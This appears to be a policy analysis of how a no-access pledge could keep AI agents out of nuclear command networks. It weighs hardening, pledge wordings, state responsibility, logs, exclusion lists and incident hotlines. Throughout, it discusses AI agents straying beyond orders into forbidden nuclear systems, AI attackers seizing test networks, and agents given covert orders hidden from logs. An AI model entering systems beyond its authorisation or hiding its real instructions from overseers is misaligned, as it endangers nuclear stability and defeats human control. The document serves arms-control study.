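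The runs lasted only about six hours. In an earlier study that Balassone and colleagues cite, an AI attacker with no opponent took over the whole military network in about 48 hours of total work, compared with four hours for the company network. The attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6, is also from February 2026. By December, newer models had taken over AISI's hardened test network, although it had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models some help. Barriers probably still delay attackers, but B shouldn't assume they will keep the newest models out.

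A stronger AI defender limited the damage in the company runs, where attackers took an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when the smaller model did. The defenders also made serious mistakes. In one run, a script meant to protect the workstations left behind a readable password, which the attacker used. In another, the defender's overly aggressive security changes caused five incidents. A company can recover from being locked out of its own server for an hour, but a similar lockout could cut B off from its missile units, which is what B was trying to prevent.

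Formal verification is a more ambitious kind of hardening. Engineers state precisely what a program must never do, then construct a mathematical proof that it can't, and a computer checks the proof. For instance, they might prove that no incoming message can make the relay's software write outside its own memory. This would rule out a class of flaws, including undiscovered ones.

Writing such proofs takes experts a long time, so engineers have mostly used the method on small programs. AI could make it more practical, because a model can attempt a proof many times and the computer rejects the attempts that fail. There is no public evidence that any government has used AI this way on NC3 software.

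A proof covers only the property the engineers wrote down, and usually assumes the hardware works as expected. It wouldn't stop an intruder who has a valid password, a supplier who alters a chip, or a technician who works for A. To produce a proof, the engineers would need the source code and a clear description of what the program should do, and B may have neither for an old relay that technicians have modified for decades. Formal verification therefore looks more useful for new NC3 equipment than for old.

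Hardening and a pledge also reduce different parts of the risk. In the earlier example, B thought A had a 60% chance of being able to get in. B also thought there was a 50% chance that A would get in if it could, or 20% with a pledge. Suppose hardening cuts the 60% to 15%.

| | No pledge | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| No extra hardening | 30% | 12% |
| Extra hardening | 7.5% | 3% |

With these invented numbers, hardening helps more than the pledge, but using both works better than using either alone. Hardening might also make A more willing to sign, because A would be giving up access it probably couldn't get anyway.

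### When the defender's scanner looks like an intruder

A security scanner contacts many machines, looks for weaknesses and sometimes tries passwords. An intruder exploring the network does much the same, and in Balassone and colleagues' runs, scanning and failed logins were the main signs that revealed the attackers. B's own scanner could therefore set off B's alarms. B can record its scans so that analysts recognize them, but an intruder who gets the schedule could hide their activity among the scans.

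The problem is more serious if A's scanner reaches B. Suppose A discovers a flaw in a common network device and sends an agent to find out how many such devices on the internet still have it. One belongs to a company that makes parts for B's missiles. Asking a device for its software version isn't breaking in, but B may record it as the first step of an attack. B would probably ignore the scan in quiet times, since companies see scans constantly, but might not during a crisis. The risk is smaller for isolated core systems, which internet scans can't reach, than for suppliers and shared networks.

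The scanner can also give attackers a way in, because it needs access to every machine it searches. That access is why the monitoring tool was so useful to the AI attackers who took it over. B could instead use a device that only copies network traffic and can't send commands. That would be much safer, but it would miss an implant that sends nothing, like the one in B's relay.

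## How would a pledge have to be written to cover AI?

The no-access pledge that NTI proposed in 2023 would forbid State A from breaking into State B's relay, but it predates software that might enter the relay without being told to. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 mention AI, but most omit something the older pledge covers.

### What the newer proposals say

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, came out of a dialogue among experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Under the framework, governments would promise not to develop, deploy or use "AI applications in NC3 systems" with the intent to harm, disrupt or gain unauthorized access to another party's nuclear capabilities. A separate item under the same heading reads "No cyberattacks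 on NC3 systems and critical crisis communication channels".

In the first promise, "AI applications in NC3 systems" could mean AI that a state installs in its own nuclear networks or AI that it sends into another state's. Only the second reading covers an agent that A's hackers run against B's relay.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, contains two more proposals. According to The Straits Times, Melanie Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a red line against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems.

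In May, Jiang (2026) had suggested in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the two governments explore a different commitment, not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3. It would prohibit data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that an AI system relies on, and it would apply whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. But it protects AI systems and "related systems", so it might not cover B's old relay, which may contain no AI.

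To compare the wordings, suppose A does one of four things, using AI each time:

- A's commanders order an attack that shuts down the relay.
- They order an implant that only reads messages.
- They send an agent into another network, and it enters the relay against its instructions and reads some files.
- A's intelligence service finds a flaw in the relay's network device and stores it without ever using it.

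| Wording | Ordered attack | Ordered implant | Stray intrusion | Stored flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI: no intrusions, including for spying | Breach | Breach | Breach | Allowed |
| Future of Life Institute: no AI used with harmful intent (broad reading) | Breach | Breach | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Future of Life Institute: no cyberattacks on NC3 | Breach | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Sisson: only humans may start an attack | Allowed | Allowed | Breach if entry counts as an attack | Allowed |
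| Jiang, September: no autonomous AI attacks | Allowed | Allowed | Breach if entry counts as an attack | Allowed |
| Jiang, May: no attacks on AI within NC3 | Breach if the relay counts as a related system | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

Many of the uncertain entries depend on whether "attack" includes a covert intrusion that changes nothing, and a government that had just planted an implant would say it doesn't.

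No wording clearly bans storing a flaw. The intent clause comes closest because it covers developing AI as well as using it. If A built an AI tool specifically to break into B's nuclear networks, that might be a breach even before A used it. But B could not see the tool, let alone know what A intended to do with it.

### Intended attacks and authorized attacks

An intent clause would probably excuse the stray agent's intrusion, since A's government didn't mean it to enter the relay. B couldn't rely on the agent's choice to go in, because the framework is about what the parties intend and the agent isn't a party. The clause would also make B infer A's motives from an implant, which a no-access pledge was supposed to make unnecessary. And if A faces no penalty for accidents, it has less reason to keep its agents well away from anything nuclear.

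A human-authority rule could cover the stray agent, but A's commanders could still order a hundred agents to shut down every missile relay in B without breaking it. Sisson probably left this gap deliberately, because she is trying to prevent a malfunction from starting a war. Her rule would also restrict governments much less than a pledge to give up attacks on NC3 altogether, so the American experts in the Carnegie dialogue, who wanted to keep the option of such attacks, might have accepted it. The rule would work better as an addition to a no-access pledge than as a replacement for one.

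The pledge also needs to specify what the human must know about the target. If an officer approves an operation against what A believes is an ordinary communications post, a human has started it, but no human has decided to enter a nuclear network. A stricter version would require approval from someone who knows the target is nuclear. NTI would go further and require approval from the officials who can order nuclear use.

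Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they don't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. One country might think it enough for an officer to approve a month-long campaign, while the other expects an officer to approve each new machine that an agent enters, and both could truthfully say that humans were in control.

The simplest way around these gaps is for the pledge to describe the result instead of the motive or the decision-maker. For example, each government could promise that its cyber operations will not enter the other's NC3, whether people or software carry them out, and even if no one intended it. That would cover the first three cases in the table, but it is a harder promise to make because A would be guaranteeing the behaviour of agents it doesn't fully control.

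### Is a government responsible for its agents?

International law already has a rule for soldiers and officials who disobey orders. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works for the United Nations, completed a set of articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments often rely on the articles, although they aren't a treaty. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its armed forces, counts as the conduct of the state. Under Article 7, this remains true when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided it is acting in its official capacity. A is therefore responsible if one of its military hackers disobeys orders by entering the relay while on duty.

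The Commission was thinking of people and institutions, not software, and an AI agent is more naturally treated as a tool of the unit that launched it. A would still be responsible for what the agent did, because the unit is an organ of the state, and A could hardly be less responsible for its software than for a disobedient officer.

A might plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. Article 23 rules out this defense if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk of it. After the incidents of 2026, no government could easily claim that it couldn't have foreseen a stray agent. A would have a better case if a third country had hijacked the agent, although B could still blame A for poor security.

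The articles set out when conduct counts as a state's own, but whether that conduct breaks the pledge depends on the pledge's wording. Under an intent clause, the agent's entry could therefore be A's act without being a breach. The articles also cover only legal obligations, and the pledge would be a political promise. B therefore couldn't use the articles to claim compensation merely because A had broken the pledge, though the intrusion might violate some other legal rule. If the drafters want the Article 7 principle to apply, they should write it into the pledge.

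A company's conduct is harder to attribute to a state. Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the particular operations, and found that US funding, training and arming of the Contra rebels did not make all of their conduct attributable to the United States. Under that standard, an agent that escapes from a company's training run would not be acting for the government, even if the military is one of the company's customers.

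B might not believe in that separation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of US state power.

Under the principle of due diligence, a government can still be at fault for failing to prevent harm. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters did to British warships. The court didn't establish who had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. States disagree about whether a similar duty binds them in cyberspace, so a pledge should spell it out. For example, state A could promise that once it learns a company's agent has entered state B's NC3, it will make the company stop the agent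 and will tell B.

But A may not find out. No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Some states have passed such laws. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September commits them to identifying and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting those problems and doesn't require companies to notify a regulator. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it spreads that power across several agencies, and many of its best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. A promise to notify the other side about company agents would therefore need domestic reporting rules to support it.

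### "It was an accident"

If B finds A's agent in the relay, A may say that the agent strayed. That could be true, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would say the same, so B would probably be sceptical. Jiang describes very low trust between China and the United States on cybersecurity, with frequent accusations on both sides, and a Chinese worry that the United States plans to disable missiles by hacking them before launch.

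A remedy helps with this problem only if an honest government finds it easier to carry out than a dishonest one does. Patell and Guest make a related point about a question with much higher stakes, whether the United States would use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. An aggressive state may make sacrifices to look restrained if it expects to gain enough later.

Prompt notice does fairly well on this test. An honest government that finds its agent in the relay can report it at once, while a government that wants to keep an implant there would lose the implant by reporting it. Suppose there are 100 intrusions into B's NC3, of which 20 were accidents and 80 were deliberate. If A calls all of them accidents only after B finds them, B learns nothing from the claim, and the chance that any one was an accident stays at 20%.

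If A reports half of its real accidents before B finds them, but only 2% of its deliberate intrusions, B gets 10 honest reports and 1.6 false ones, so a report is about 86% likely to be true. A report is less credible if A can tell that B has begun searching the relay, because A may then report a deliberate intrusion to get its excuse in first. If A did so for a quarter of its deliberate intrusions, there would be 20 false reports for every 10 honest ones, and a report would be only 33% likely to be true.

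A notice rule also makes an honest but inattentive government look worse. If A reports 2% of its deliberate intrusions, an unreported intrusion has only an 11% chance of being an accident, so the 10 accidents that A failed to report would probably be taken for deliberate intrusions. The 2026 incidents suggest that such unreported accidents could be common, since OpenAI needed four days to connect its agents to an attack that the victim had already disclosed.

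A pledge also has to give states a reason to report accidental intrusions. If B treats a reported accident as an act of war, A will keep quiet and hope that B's technicians miss it. But if B accepts every report without complaint, A can deliberately send agents into NC3 and apologise whenever it expects B to find them. A middle course would be to treat every entry as a breach, but a less serious one if A reported it early, withdrew the agent and explained how it got there.

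### Can logs prove an accident?

A could support its explanation with the agent's log, which would record its orders, its reasoning and every command it ran. A could give B a digital fingerprint of the log each day, before any dispute arose, to show later that nobody had rewritten it.

But a dishonest government could log an order to stay out of nuclear systems and give the AI agent its real order by another route. Logs would still make lying harder, because the deception would take planning and investigators might notice that the agent's behaviour didn't fit its logged orders, though they would be weak evidence against a careful intelligence service.

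Proving that an intrusion was accidental would also harm an honest government. Suppose A's agent was in B's army supply network when it found a way into the relay. To prove that the agent entered the relay by accident, A would have to show B that it had broken into the supply network, how it had done so, and what it was looking for. The pledge doesn't forbid breaking into the supply network, but A would lose its access there and possibly the ability to use the same methods elsewhere.

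War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the same difficulty in agreements to limit AI development. Each extra assurance a country gives may expose valuable information, but withholding that information leaves doubt. Better AI worsens the problem, because the analysis that helps one side detect cheating also helps it learn other secrets. The article gives the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

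Jiang suggests that countries could handle emergencies involving unmanned equipment or space assets the way they investigate air accidents under the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), where the aim is to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. This approach might encourage A to hand over its logs. But B would be unlikely to set aside the question of blame, because A may have had a good reason to enter the relay, whereas an airline has little reason to crash its own plane.

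### Exclusion lists and the secrets they reveal

Keeping agents out of NC3 entirely would be better. A could give each agent a list of forbidden systems and have its software block any attempt to connect to them. The block would work well for a known address. It would stop even an agent that disobeyed its instructions, as long as the block was outside the agent's control.

Either country could write the list, but both options have problems. If B supplies it, A learns where to look, as it would from the lists that the Carnegie paper considered. If A writes it, A will leave out any nuclear system it doesn't know about, perhaps including the relay. If B captured an agent carrying A's list, B would also learn how much A knew about B's nuclear networks. A third country that captured such an agent would get a partial map of those networks.

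B could try to disguise its list by giving A a digital fingerprint of each forbidden address instead of the address itself. The agent would fingerprint each address before connecting to it and stop if it found a match. But the older internet address system, which is still common, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer could fingerprint them all within an hour or so and recover B's list.

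B could also hide its nuclear systems by listing them among non-nuclear ones. If B listed 50 nuclear systems and 950 others, A would know only that each entry had a 5% chance of being nuclear. But A would have promised to stay out of 950 non-nuclear systems, and B would be tempted to use those entries to protect its most valuable conventional targets. A would probably demand a limit on the length of the list, which would make it harder for B to hide its nuclear systems.

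A could adopt a broader rule that forbids its agents to enter any of B's military communications without special permission, or to enter any system outside a short list of approved targets. B wouldn't have to disclose anything, and the rule would protect nuclear systems that A didn't know about, provided they weren't among the approved targets. But A would give up intelligence it could otherwise have collected on B's conventional forces. Patell and Guest also list the option of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that describes how it should behave. That might help an agent recognise a situation nobody had listed, although B couldn't easily check that A's military was using the version with the rule in it.

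Human approval could stop an agent that was about to leave its scope, but it would not stop an agent whose target A had mislabelled. It also does little to expose a lie, because a government that wants to enter the relay will approve the operation.

If A leaves an agent working inside an isolated network with no connection home, the agent can't request approval, receive an updated list or be told that A has signed a pledge. A would have to set such agents to delete themselves by a fixed date. The pledge would also need a grace period for removing implants that were already in place when the two governments signed.

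Jiang is also concerned about defensive AI that reacts automatically, according to The Straits Times. B's defensive agent might trace an intruder back into A's network and enter a nuclear system there while trying to stop the attack. A pledge that mentioned only offensive operations could fail to cover this, so the pledge should also apply to defensive agents.

### The incident channel of September 2026

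Prompt notice requires a way to reach the other government. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments also created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was due to meet by November.

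The statements don't define "incident". Shortly before the two leaders met again in November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. By late November, there was no public announcement that either government had answered these questions or that the channel was working.

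Who staffs each end of the notification channel matters especially for a no-access pledge. US officials proposed the mechanism at a meeting between the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier. If economic officials also run the channel, they may know nothing about a secret military operation that has gone wrong. On each side, someone with access to their own country's most sensitive hacking programmes would have to be able to use the channel within minutes or hours.

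The existing US-China military hotline has a discouraging record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An AI channel could have the same problem. The two countries could partly solve it by agreeing in advance on a standard message that junior officers could send without approval, saying only that an operation was unauthorized and that an investigation had started.

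The US and Chinese militaries still talk. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and Trump and Xi later agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". That plan would be a natural place for rules about AI incidents.

The hotline also needs protection. If an attack on B's networks also cut off the hotline, A couldn't explain itself. The Future of Life Institute framework therefore puts crisis communications off-limits to cyberattack and recommends keeping them physically separate from other networks.

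### The unwritten understanding of November

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding that humans would always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, a vaguer statement that doesn't mention military decisions.

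Even Bessent's version would let a human order an agent to attack B's relay. It is also unclear whether planting an implant is a "major military action", since spies secretly plant them in peacetime. The first part of his description is broader because it covers any military decision, and an agent decides which machine to enter next many times in an operation. The two leaders probably didn't mean to require human involvement in each of those decisions, but without a written text, neither side can show the other what they agreed.

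Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that governments still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The four cases in the table could be a modest start. American and Chinese officials could separately write down whether the November understanding allows each one, then compare their answers to see how much they had agreed on.

### A promise without inspectors

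B can look for violations of a no-access pledge by searching its own network for intruders, but it can't inspect the lists in A's agents or be sure that A's logs are complete. Much of what this kind of pledge would add for AI is therefore hard to verify. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejects AI commitments with China for a similar reason, because "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He was talking about slowing AI development, which is harder to check than a no-access pledge because it happens inside the other country's laboratories.

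The political scientist Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks (2026), thinks it is a mistake to judge the September agreement as arms control. It has no verification or enforcement and doesn't limit what either country can build. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to help rivals communicate and avoid a war neither wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centers' role to cyber crises.

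The closest precedent for reporting a stray agent in a nuclear network is from October 2016, when President Barack Obama used the link to warn Putin about interference in the US election. But Obama was complaining about something Russia had done. To report an accident, A would have to admit to an intrusion that B might never have found, which is much harder in the middle of a crisis.

Lonergan accepts that confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Governments can also become so absorbed in negotiating that they lose sight of the practical benefit. She doesn't expect the measures to deter a state that has decided to attack.

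Even then, she sees one advantage, because a sudden departure from agreed habits can give early warning. If A had promptly reported three stray agents in calmer years but not a fourth that B found during a crisis, B would have some reason to suspect that A had sent the fourth deliberately. It wouldn't be proof, because A might not yet have noticed that the agent was missing.
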